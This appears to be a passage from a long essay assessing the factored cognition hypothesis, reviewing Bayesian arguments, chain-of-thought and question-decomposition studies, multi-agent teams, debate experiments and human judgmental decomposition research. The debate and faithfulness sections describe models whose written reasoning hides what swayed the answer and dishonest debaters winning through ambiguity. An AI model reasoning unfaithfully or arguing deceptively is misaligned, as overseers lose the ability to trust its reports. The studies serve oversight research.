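Only a test outside crisp domains can separate the two remaining hypotheses. Suppose that, after the first success in mathematics, a team tries decomposition on policy questions. The chance of success is 60% if reasoning decomposes generally and 10% otherwise. Success would raise the probability of the general hypothesis from 47% to 84%, and failure would lower it to 29%. One such test is more informative than any number of further successes in mathematics.

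A test outside crisp domains is harder to score, because experts do not reliably agree on which answers are good and may call a failure a success or the reverse. If they are wrong 30% of the time, a reported success raises the probability of the general hypothesis only to 59%. In its experiment with film reviews, Ought partly avoided this problem by using only claims that an expert was nearly sure about, but this also made the task more like a crisp one.

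Levy adds that a single case can test a theory only if the researcher says in advance which results would count for and against it. Ought did not do this with the film reviews, so a reader sympathetic to the hypothesis can point to the rule Ought fitted to the data, and a sceptic can point to the less favourable rules.

### Why some failures count for little

In the calculation, failure in mathematics is damaging because success had a 90% chance if the general hypothesis was true. Ought, however, seems to have looked for tasks where success would support a safety case (an argument that developers can use an AI system safely), rather than tasks where failure would refute the factored cognition hypothesis. One goal was for people with little time to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of them had read. If they could, it would be much more plausible that people can supervise work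 that none of them could do alone.

Failure would have been much less informative, because a small group of people would probably fail at this even if the hypothesis were true. The hypothesis is about trees that may contain millions of helpers. Ought had discussed ways of getting larger trees, such as having programs do some of the splitting or storing answers for helpers to reuse.

Suppose the chance of success on such an exercise is 2% if reasoning decomposes nowhere and 20% under each of the other two hypotheses. Success would again raise the probability of the general hypothesis from 33% to about 48%, while failure would lower it only to 31%. Nobody had good reason to expect inexperienced players to succeed in ten-minute turns, so the programmers' relay should probably count for little too.

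This was a reasonable strategy for an organisation that wanted to build something. But it is frustrating for sceptics, because a supporter can always answer a failure by saying that the tree was too small. Gerring argues that single cases are most decisive for theories that make precise predictions. During the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers confirmed Einstein's prediction of how far stars near the sun would appear out of place, which no other theory had predicted. The factored cognition hypothesis doesn't specify how many helpers a question needs or how much worse than an expert they may do. To make the hypothesis possible to refute, its supporters would have to choose an easy problem, state how many helpers should be enough to solve it, and accept failure as evidence against it.

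### Is mathematics also a hard case?

The crisp-only and general hypotheses came out equal because success was equally likely under both. If success is more likely under the general hypothesis, then success favours it over the crisp-only one. The next table varies the chance of success under these two hypotheses and keeps it at 10% under "nowhere".

| Chance of success if only crisp domains decompose | Chance of success if reasoning decomposes generally | Crisp-only after success | General after success | General after failure |
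|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 47% | 47% | 9% |
| 90% | 100% | 45% | 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 90% | 38% | 56% | 7% |
| 30% | 90% | 23% | 69% | 6% |

Raising the probability of success under the general hypothesis from 90% to 100% makes little difference to what success shows, because 90% is already close to the maximum. Lowering the probability of success under the crisp-only hypothesis matters more. Anyone who calls mathematics a hard case therefore needs to explain why people who think only crisp tasks decompose should have expected failure there.

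Mathematics is not a hard case just because proofs are long and a single mistake ruins them. Mechanical checking helps with both problems, and it is one of the features that make mathematics crisp. If checking leaves each lemma with a 0.01% chance of being wrong, a proof with 179 lemmas has a 98% chance of being right. An argument about the road charge with only 20 necessary steps, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, has a 36% chance of being right.

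Lean can reject a false lemma, but it cannot supply the insight behind a proof, such as Euclid's idea of multiplying the primes together and adding one. Someone who believes that only crisp tasks decompose, and only because their parts are easy to state, combine and check, has no particular reason to expect separate helpers to find such an idea. If the helpers did find it, that would be evidence for a broader hypothesis about decomposition.

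### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Critics of factored cognition often use the same fact to argue that helpers would not find it. When Ramanujan heard the puzzle about a street where the house numbers on either side of one house have equal sums, he decided that the answer should be a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him. This account contains two sub-questions, but neither would have helped anybody else. If such insight comes without visible steps, there seems to be nothing to give a helper.

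One answer is that intuition is nothing special. When you catch a ball, your brain works out where it will land, and you are not aware of how. The same is true when you see 5 × 8 and think "40". People don't call the multiplication intuition, because they could explain the result afterwards by adding five eights. Similarly, a mathematician might feel sure that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later. The proof can't have made her sure, but she will probably cite it instead of her intuition. On this view, "intuition" is a word for results that people can't yet explain, and nearly all thinking consists of hidden steps.

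We can then describe a person's mind as a stock of operations that feel like single steps. Many programmers know that 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Other people have to double 2 nine times, and may need to split the last doubling, 512 + 512, into 500 + 500 and 12 + 12. Ramanujan had an unusually powerful operation for certain problems, much as a chess master can see at a glance that a position is promising.

This makes the example somewhat less mysterious, but the example still counts against factored cognition. A tree of assistants has to end in steps that can't be split further and that somebody just does. People usually learn new steps of this kind through talent and long experience, perhaps thousands of hours, and an assistant who works for fifteen minutes and then leaves has no time for that. Developers could recruit experts, who already know many such steps, but the tree would not add many more.

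The tree may not need Ramanujan's operation, however, if it can reach the same result in smaller steps. For the puzzle as he heard it, it can. If the house has number *m* on a street of *n* houses, the condition that the two sums are equal simplifies to

*m*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

The street has between 50 and 500 houses, so 451 helpers could each take one value of *n* and test whether *n*(*n* + 1)/2 is a square number. No one would need any insight beyond school algebra. Only the helper with 288 would report a success, since 288 × 289/2 = 41,616 = 204².

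These helpers would lack the continued fraction, which solves the puzzle for streets of every length. The next street that works has 1,681 houses, and each one after that is almost six times as long as the last. The tenth, counting from a street with a single house, has 11,309,768. A tree that tests every length up to that one needs more than eleven million helpers, while the continued fraction gives the answer after a few lines of arithmetic. The example shows that splitting a problem in the obvious way can take vastly more work than understanding it, not that a tree would fail to answer the question. For many problems, though, no tree that anyone could build would be large enough.

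### How favourable mathematics really is

The objection assumes that reasoning is easier to decompose in mathematics than in other fields. This seems right for finished arguments. Even insight causes less trouble in mathematics, because mathematicians can often replace it with a proof. By contrast, a planner with thirty years of experience may be sure that a junction will jam without ever being able to say why, and someone who sees only her statement can't do much with it.

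Mathematics is much less clearly a favourable case when it comes to searching for useful sub-questions. Nothing in Euclid's theorem suggests Lemma 2, but the official thought of pollution, trade and poorer drivers almost immediately. If useful sub-questions are often this easy to find outside mathematics, *q*(mathematics) is not an upper bound for the search, and failure to discover proofs by decomposition would be weaker evidence against using decomposition for policy.

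A critic can reply that the official's sub-questions were easy to find because they didn't have to be the right ones, whereas a mathematician who picks a useless lemma is left without a proof.

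## Language models: does working in steps help outside mathematics?

Language models make it easier to test decomposition outside fields like mathematics, because a researcher can give one model thousands of questions from many fields and vary only how it works on them. But studies that are often cited together measure different things. Some researchers compare a model's immediate answers with those it gives after writing out steps, with the whole question in view. Some split a question and have the model answer each sub-question in a separate context, where it can't see the rest. Others train a model on mathematics and test it on another subject. Only the second method tests the factored cognition hypothesis directly, because the hypothesis is about helpers who don't know the larger question.

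### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For 1,856 minus 2, it might write "1,856 minus 2 equals 1,854" instead of just "1,854". By 2024, many researchers assumed that writing one helps with almost any question that takes reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues tested this assumption in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024). They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences held that year and found 110 that compared chains of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets.

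In the published comparisons, writing out steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network. The average gain was 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. The models got more than four in ten of those questions wrong, so they had ample room to improve.

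The new experiments had similar results. Working in steps raised scores by as much as 41.6 and 66.9 points on two collections of mathematics problems. It brought little or no gain on commonsense questions, such as where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from mathematics to the humanities, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or in the model's output. Because the model can write the sign itself, the equals sign test sorts items partly by how the model worked on them, not only by subject.

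Sprague and colleagues also tested which part of problem-solving the steps improve. They had models turn a problem into a formal plan, such as a short program, and then either state the answer directly, work through the plan in steps, or pass it to software that ran it. Most of the gain came from working through the plan rather than from having one, and the software usually did this better than the models. This fits the river question, where nothing is left to work out once you have thought of a waterfall. It also suggests a chain of thought would help more with calculating the revenue from a road charge than with deciding whether the charge is fair.

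Working in steps produced large gains on a few tests outside mathematics, including one on legal arguments and one on moral scenarios. But each item in the moral test asks two independent questions at once, so the steps may have helped models keep the two verdicts separate rather than reach better ones. Working in steps produced no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts in turn.

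None of this shows that reasoning outside mathematics can't be decomposed. The study tests working in steps, and a model that writes a chain of thought has the question and all its earlier steps in its context, so it never has to pass part of the work to a solver that can't see the rest. Sprague and colleagues deliberately left out methods that split a question into parts and answer them in separate calls. They also measured accuracy, but a supervisor might want to see steps that don't improve accuracy, as long as they show how the model reached its answer.

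### Models trained to reason

Sprague and colleagues mostly tested models that were prompted to reason. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length, often by rewarding them for correct final answers. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports a large early gain in mathematics: GPT-4o scored 13.4% on a 2024 competition, while the reasoning model o1 scored 83.3%. The paper's own benchmark covers many kinds of reasoning. Larger models had the smallest advantage over smaller ones on tasks about humour, common sense and causation, and the largest on tasks that involve an algorithm or many steps. The pattern was clearer when the researchers compared a reasoning model with a general one.

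Trained reasoning can also help a great deal with language, at least where it has an explicit structure. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports tests on sentences with nested clauses, like the one in its title. At the sixth level of complexity, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on easy questions by 48.9 points when the sentence described something implausible, but by only 13.7 points when it was plausible. A reader can often guess who did what in a plausible sentence, but has to follow the grammar in an implausible one. Even with reasoning, the models got only about 60% of the hard questions about very complex sentences right.

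The results are less consistent where the structure is less explicit. Most people who hear "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you £5" conclude that they won't get the £5 if they don't mow the lawn, although this doesn't follow in formal logic. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports that reasoning models are nearly perfect where everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic, but match everyday reasoning much less closely where the two differ. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares models on three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Reasoning models had a clear advantage on one test, lost every comparison on another, and lost most comparisons on the third.

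Longer reasoning also doesn't seem to help models ignore irrelevant information. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading extra passage. Reasoning raised accuracy overall, but the passage reduced accuracy as much in models that reason by default as in models that cannot reason this way. A helper given only the relevant part of the task would not have had this problem, but someone would first have had to decide which part was relevant.

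Forecasting is closer to the questions that officials face. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes models that predict which research ideas will work. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3, a model trained to reason, by about five points, and GPT-5 improved with more thinking, though by less each time. But when the researchers merely asked Llama 3.1, an older model, to reason first, its accuracy fell from 30.0% to 27.4%. They also trained small versions of Qwen3 for the task. On a separate set of ideas, a version trained to answer directly reached 63.4%, while the versions trained to reason reached 56.5% to 67.5%, depending on the training method. So reasoning may help with forecasts, but here it made only a modest difference to models already trained on the task.

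In all these tests, the model worked in steps with the whole question in view. Together, the results suggest that Sprague and colleagues' division between mathematics or logic and everything else is now too sharp. Steps tend to help when a model has something definite to keep track of, whether that is a sentence or a calculation.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Developers train language models heavily on mathematics partly because a program can check the answers, and they hope the skill will transfer to other subjects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with over 20 existing models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other domains.

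To find out why, they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the copy learned to imitate a larger model's step-by-step solutions, limited to those with correct final answers. In reinforcement learning, the copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when its answer was correct. The table gives accuracy in percent.

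| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (mean of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Commonsense (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

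Imitation and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics scores, but imitation made it worse at programming, medicine, commonsense and following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table, though by very different amounts. The planning score rose by more than 50 points, but it may have started so low partly because the model had not yet learned to give answers in the required form. The average gain was about 10 points on science, programming and medicine, compared with 26 on mathematics.

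Huan and colleagues think the difference arises because imitation changes the model more. They compared each copy's next-word probabilities with the original model's and found that imitation had shifted them much further than reinforcement learning had, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics. Reinforcement learning had mainly affected logical words such as "but" and "so".

Model size also seems to matter. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares models trained to reason on mathematics with models trained to reason on general material. Among smaller models, those trained on mathematics did much worse on general tasks. At 14 billion parameters, they nearly matched the others on multiple-choice questions (90.3% against 90.4%) but still trailed on open-ended ones. Models that learned from the same mathematical material without writing out their reasoning had no such disadvantage, so the content alone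 can't explain the gap.

These studies test whether skill transfers, not whether a question can be split. A medical student who practises equations may become more careful about diagnosis, but that wouldn't show that strangers could each work out part of a diagnosis. A question might also split well among helpers who had never practised mathematics. Transfer matters to developers who want to use mathematics for training, but it provides little evidence for or against the factored cognition hypothesis.

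### Answering the parts separately

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues came much closer to testing the hypothesis in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They used a model from the Claude 1.3 generation and 300 questions from each of four tests, none of them mathematical. In factored decomposition, the model first writes a list of sub-questions. It then answers each sub-question in a new conversation that contains neither the original question nor the other sub-questions. It may revise the list after seeing the answers. Finally, it answers the original question using all the sub-questions and their answers.

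For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model writes sub-questions about when each band formed, gets the answers 1996 and 2004, and compares them. The researchers also tested a version in which the model writes and answers the sub-questions in a single context. The table again gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | TruthfulQA | Mean |
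|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, after worked examples | 77.0 | 79.0 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 79.7 |
| Chain of thought | 87.3 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 78.7 | 86.0 |
| Sub-questions in one context | 86.7 | 88.0 | 90.3 | 77.3 | 85.6 |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 83.0 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 75.3 | 81.8 |

Breaking the reasoning into sub-questions lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points compared with an ordinary chain of thought. Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts lowered it by another 3.8 points. That method still did better than direct answers on average, but nearly all of the advantage came from HotpotQA and StrategyQA, which the researchers had chosen because their questions suit reasoning in steps. On the elementary science questions in OpenBookQA, it did slightly worse than direct answers.

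The benefit was in faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning reflects what leads the model to its answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from there. The final answer changed for 9.6% of questions with a chain of thought and 33.6% with separate contexts, so the model relied more on its written steps when it used separate contexts. In another test, a wrong answer suggested by the user lowered accuracy by 21.3 points with a chain of thought and 9.2 points with separate contexts. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so a reader of the chain of thought would not have learned why the answer was wrong.

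Isolation therefore has another advantage, because a helper who doesn't know the larger question can't slant the answer towards what the asker hopes to hear. A supervisor might well accept losing four points in exchange for reasoning that is easier to trust. But if the final answer depends more on each step, a mistake in a step is also more likely to make that answer wrong. A chain of thought can contain an error and still end with the right answer, because the answer depends only partly on the written steps.

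Some sub-questions failed because they made no sense without the original question. The researchers noticed this while developing the method and added examples to discourage it, but it still happened. Sometimes the model repeated an unanswerable sub-question without adding the missing context. "Is the burden on poorer drivers acceptable?" has the same problem, though a few more words would often have been enough to fix the model's sub-questions.

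The results are among the most direct evidence for decomposition outside mathematics, but they don't extend to questions that require judgment, because all four tests have answer keys. Once the model knows when two bands formed, comparing the years is as mechanical as any step in Euclid's proof. We also can't tell from this study alone how much separate contexts would lower a current model's accuracy.

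#### The same loss in mathematics

A model can lose context in mathematics too. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had 21 open models of up to 24 billion parameters solve mathematics problems in three or four stages. In one condition, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the other, every stage also received the original problem. The stages and their instructions were the same in both conditions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had changed the number of calls to the model as well as the context each call received, so their comparison did not isolate the effect of context.

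The model gemma-3-12B had the largest loss in the main comparison. It solved 15.0% of the problems in one collection when the stages couldn't see the original problem, 55.5% when they could, and 79.5% when it worked alone in a single call. A newer model, gemma-4-12B, lost 37 points in the same way.

Much of the loss depended on the instruction about what to pass to the next stage. Suppose Tom is twice as old as Ann and their ages add up to 36. If the first stage lists only the total and the question "How old is Tom?", nobody can solve the problem from that list. In a three-stage version, Bu and colleagues told one stage to pass on the quantities and "every relationship stated between them". This cut gemma-3-12B's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0 and reduced the loss for all nine models they tried on that collection. So even in mathematics, a sub-question is self-contained only if someone writes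 these relationships down.

Bu and colleagues often found a far larger loss than the four points that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found, but this doesn't mean that mathematics is harder to split than general knowledge. Bu and colleagues didn't let the models choose their own sub-questions. They passed the whole problem along a fixed chain, much as the programmers took turns at Project Euler puzzles. They also used fairly small models, and stronger ones might write better notes.

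#### Tasks that run in parallel and tasks that run in sequence

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested splitting on larger practical tasks by comparing single agents with teams of agents. An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as searching the web or running code, and uses the result to choose the next one. The study covered 260 configurations, with the same tools and total computation. On financial analysis, the best team did 80.8% better than a single agent. This is a relative gain, so a score of 30% would rise to about 54%. On a planning task from a game, every kind of team did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent.

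Kim and colleagues' study also tests splitting work into separate contexts, but less strictly than Radhakrishnan and colleagues' study, since most of the teams could exchange messages. The best team for financial analysis had a coordinator that could check the agents' work before combining it. Checking seems to matter outside mathematics too. By Kim and colleagues' measure, agents working independently multiplied errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents with a coordinator.

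The success of decomposition seems to depend more on whether the parts can proceed in parallel than on how clearly defined the domain is. Splitting the work helped most in financial analysis, a messier domain where one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its debts. It did great harm in the planning game, which has exact rules and a clear goal but where each move limits the next. *MiroFlow* (2026) reports a similar pattern in research tasks that involve the web. Several agents usually did better than one, but not on a test called GAIA, where the steps depend strongly on each other. In one case an agent misread a blurry image, and the next agent accepted the result because it had no access to the image.

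Splitting a task can also help when a single context contains too much. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one agent with several on questions that require a chain of facts, allowing both the same amount of thinking. The single agent did better in normal conditions, but agents working in sequence did better when the researchers corrupted a large part of the text, perhaps because they filtered out some of the damage. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) explains such results with a simple model in which an agent makes more mistakes as its context grows and every hand-over loses some information. Splitting therefore does more harm than good when contexts are short, but it can help when they are long and the task divides well, as with a long table of prices in which each investor's transactions form a separate calculation.

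Long tasks matter most for supervision, since nobody needs to split a question that one person can judge. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent already solves more than about 45% of a task. A supporter of factored cognition could reasonably reply that the hypothesis was meant for tasks where a single helper fails. But splitting did worst on sequential tasks, which is more worrying for the official. She can have pollution and trade studied in parallel, but not the charge and the bus timetable, because each depends on the other.

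### Debate on mathematics and other subjects

In debate, the judge normally sees the whole question and hears arguments about it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each, using strong language models as debaters and mostly weaker models as judges. It compared debate with letting the judge answer alone and with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong.

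Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Whether debate was better than the judge answering alone depended mainly on whether the judge had the same information as the debaters. On reading tasks, where only the debaters had the article, debate helped all but the weakest judge. In five other text-only tasks, the judge and debaters had the same information. These covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. Across the five together, debate helped one judge slightly, made no clear difference to another, and was worse than answering alone for the weakest. Debate therefore helped more with ordinary prose than with the group that included mathematics, but this was probably because the debaters could quote an article that the judge hadn't read.

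The judges' mistakes also differed by subject. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about artificial logic problems, and in eleven of these the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. The other twelve came from TruthfulQA. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that suited its answer. A better judge would avoid most of the logical errors, but might not help with ambiguous questions, because someone has to decide what they mean.

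More recent results also depend heavily on the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and another agreed or disagreed with it. Compared with hearing only the proposer, this improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism. In programming, a critic can name an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through it, but a critic who calls the road charge unfair can't offer a comparable check.

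Debate is meant to decompose an argument by narrowing a large claim, over several rounds, to one small enough to check. But Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Elasky and colleagues found that a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit. The debates therefore seem to have helped more by providing a second opinion than by breaking arguments into steps. The tasks may have been too short to need more rounds, and neither team trained its models to debate. For now, these experiments are better evidence that criticism helps than that long arguments can be decomposed, even in mathematics.

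Both studies used only questions with an agreed answer. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic because they could check the solutions automatically, and they treat any benefit in fuzzier domains as a hypothesis for future work. Kenton and colleagues used questions from almost every subject in MMLU, but left out business ethics because its questions lack clearly right and wrong answers.

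## Human judgments divided into parts: what the studies found

Psychologists compared judgments made as a whole with judgments made in parts decades before anyone could run the same comparison on language models. Their results are the strongest evidence against the objection that decomposition depends on the special features of mathematics. People often judged better when they divided a question into parts, even though nobody could prove any of the steps and, in some studies, nobody knew the right way to combine the parts.

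### Guessing a number in parts

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students to estimate quantities whose true values the researchers knew. Roughly half of each class, chosen at random, estimated the quantities directly. The other half answered smaller questions, and the researchers combined their answers by simple arithmetic.

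The hardest quantity to estimate was the number of postcards received in a contest. A radio station and a chewing-gum company had promised a free rock concert to whichever Philadelphia high school sent in the most postcards with "Carefree Sugarless Gum" handwritten on them. Students who got the divided version had to estimate the population of the Philadelphia area, the percentage of people there who were in high school, the percentage of those pupils who took part, and the number of cards each participant sent.

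The researchers scored each estimate by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. If the true value is 10, then 2 and 50 both score 5, and a perfect estimate scores 1. They made 13 comparisons across three groups of students. The divided version did significantly better in nine and worse in only one, where the median scores were 6.0 and 5.9. Dividing the question helped most where the students knew least. In one group, the median error for the number of American families was a factor of 1.3 with either method. For the postcards, of which pupils had sent 66.5 million, it fell from 831 to 148, so even the students who worked in parts were usually wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

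The original article mistakenly gave the number of cards as 66.5 billion. Its authors missed the error in proofreading, and later papers repeated the figure without question. Dividing it by the area's population would have given more than 10,000 handwritten cards for every resident, including babies. That figure is easier to judge than a very large number because most people have some idea how many postcards one teenager can write.

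#### Errors that cancel and errors that multiply

There were 57 million families in the United States in 1970. Suppose one student thinks that the country had 250 million people and that the average family had 4.4 members. Both figures are too high by almost a quarter, since the population was about 203 million and the average about 3.6. But dividing the population by the family size gives 56.8 million families, almost exactly right. A second student also thinks the population was 250 million, but that the average family had only 2.9 members. Her answer is 86 million, which is 51% too high, although her figure for family size is slightly closer to the truth than the first student's.

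When the parts are multiplied, errors in the same direction compound. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, point out that two parts each 20% too high give an answer 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. With five such parts, the answer would be about two and a half times the true value.

MacGregor and Armstrong expected splitting to help mainly with large numbers that people are very unsure about. They tested this with 280 people and ten quantities. In the table, a typical error of 2 means the estimate was twice or half the true value. The last column compares how much people disagreed, measured by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of their estimates on a logarithmic scale.

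| Quantity | True value | Typical error, whole | Typical error, in parts | Disagreement after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | Smaller |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | Larger |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | Larger |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | Larger |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | Smaller |
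| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 | Larger |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 | Smaller |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 | Larger |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 | Smaller |
| Bushels of wheat produced in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 | Smaller |

Splitting the question reduced the error for five of the six large quantities, though the gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance. It increased the error for three of the four small ones. The worst case was the number of Argentine immigrants, which people who split the question typically got wrong by a factor of 47. A natural way to split it is to start with the US population, then estimate the share who arrived as immigrants that year and the share of those who came from Argentina.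 Even someone who puts both shares at a seemingly cautious 1% gets 25,000 from a population of 250 million, about nine times too many. More than three quarters of the people who split the question overestimated the number.

The size of the number can't be the whole explanation, because converting a distance from miles to inches makes the number much larger. MacGregor and Armstrong give two more basic conditions. People must be able to estimate the parts more accurately than the whole, and their errors in the parts must not tend strongly in the same direction. The question about Argentine immigrants met neither condition.

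Splitting also did more to prevent huge errors than to produce accurate answers. Across all ten quantities, 10.9% of whole estimates were within 10% of the true value, compared with 9.0% of divided ones.

These results count only partly against the objection. Most of the estimation questions were stated precisely and had explicit dependencies, as in mathematics. "What was the population of the US in 1970?" is as easy to give to a stranger as a lemma, and everyone knows that the parts must be multiplied. The only feature of mathematics missing was verification, so splitting could help even when nobody checked the parts, at least when there were only a handful.

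The researchers had also divided the problems themselves. In a side experiment, Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 students who made their own divisions of two of the problems with 11 who received a ready-made division. Those who made their own did worse on both problems, although the differences could have been due to chance.

### Adding up scores or trusting an expert

Research on hiring and diagnosis comes closer to the official's problem, because in those fields nobody knows in advance how the parts combine. The Apgar score, which doctors and midwives use to assess newborn babies, is a simple example. They give the baby 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, then add them up. They could instead judge the baby by overall impression.

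Psychologists call a method mechanical if it combines the information by a rule that is the same for every case, and holistic or clinical if it leaves the combining to someone's judgment. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in 2000, many of them in medicine and psychology, and found that mechanical predictions were on average about 10% more accurate. Experts did as well as the rule in many of the studies, but substantially better in only a few.

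*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined results from 25 samples in 17 studies to compare how well the two methods predicted people's job or academic performance. The predictions used information such as test scores, interviews and practical exercises, and the rule never used information that the experts lacked. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and later performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

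| What the researchers wanted to predict | Fixed rule | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results, such as completing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The rule had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 students, for whom the academic staff's ratings were considerably more accurate than the formula. Some of the rules had an advantage because researchers had fitted the weights to the same people whose results they predicted. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this. Under their strictest correction, the rule's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not outperform the rule on any of them.

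This is surprising, because the experts knew the jobs and organisations and often had more information than the rule used. The usual explanation is that experts combine the same facts differently from one case to the next. An interviewer may give a lot of weight to one candidate's exam results and hardly any to another's, without a good reason.

#### Insight and inconsistency

The lens model, a standard framework in the psychology of judgment, makes it possible to separate an expert's inconsistency from her insight. It uses four correlations:

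- *R*ₑ measures how well the best rule predicts the outcome.
- *R*ₛ measures how closely the expert's judgments follow a fixed rule of her own, which researchers find by working out the weights she uses on average.
- *G* measures how well her rule agrees with the best rule.
- *C* measures how well her departures from her own rule predict what the best rule gets wrong. It is high if she notices important things that a rule misses.

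The correlation between her judgments and the outcome is then

*G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

Suppose the best rule has a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, *G* and *R*ₛ are both 0.8, and the expert has no special insight, so *C* is 0. Her judgments then have a correlation of 0.28 with job performance, the same as the average that Kuncel and colleagues found. If someone wrote down her average weights and applied them to every candidate, the correlation would rise to 0.8 × 0.44, or 0.35. Rules fitted to experts' past judgments seem to predict better than the experts in practice too. Kuncel and colleagues describe this consistent advantage as one of the most striking findings in the field.

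The expert in this example would need a *C* of about 0.29 to match the best rule. According to Kuncel and colleagues, *C* is typically zero or very small. Experts do depart from their usual weights, but on the whole the departures don't improve their predictions.

The rule doesn't need to be very good either. Kuncel and colleagues note that a weighted sum still predicts well when the weights are somewhat wrong, unless one of them suddenly changes from positive to negative. They write that nobody has observed this in research on hiring. It can happen elsewhere, as with the commuters who move to buses that may or may not be full. But if most real considerations behave like exam results, the official could do better by adding up her helpers' scores than by thinking hard about all the considerations at once.

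That would be a serious problem for the objection, which assumes that parts can be recombined only if their dependencies are explicit, as they are in a proof. Nobody has derived a formula for good employees from first principles, yet a crude sum of scores still identifies them better than experienced people do. But the studies compared two ways of combining parts. The experts also had the test scores and interview ratings, so the results give little evidence about whether dividing up the assessment was a good idea.

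#### Which mistakes matter more

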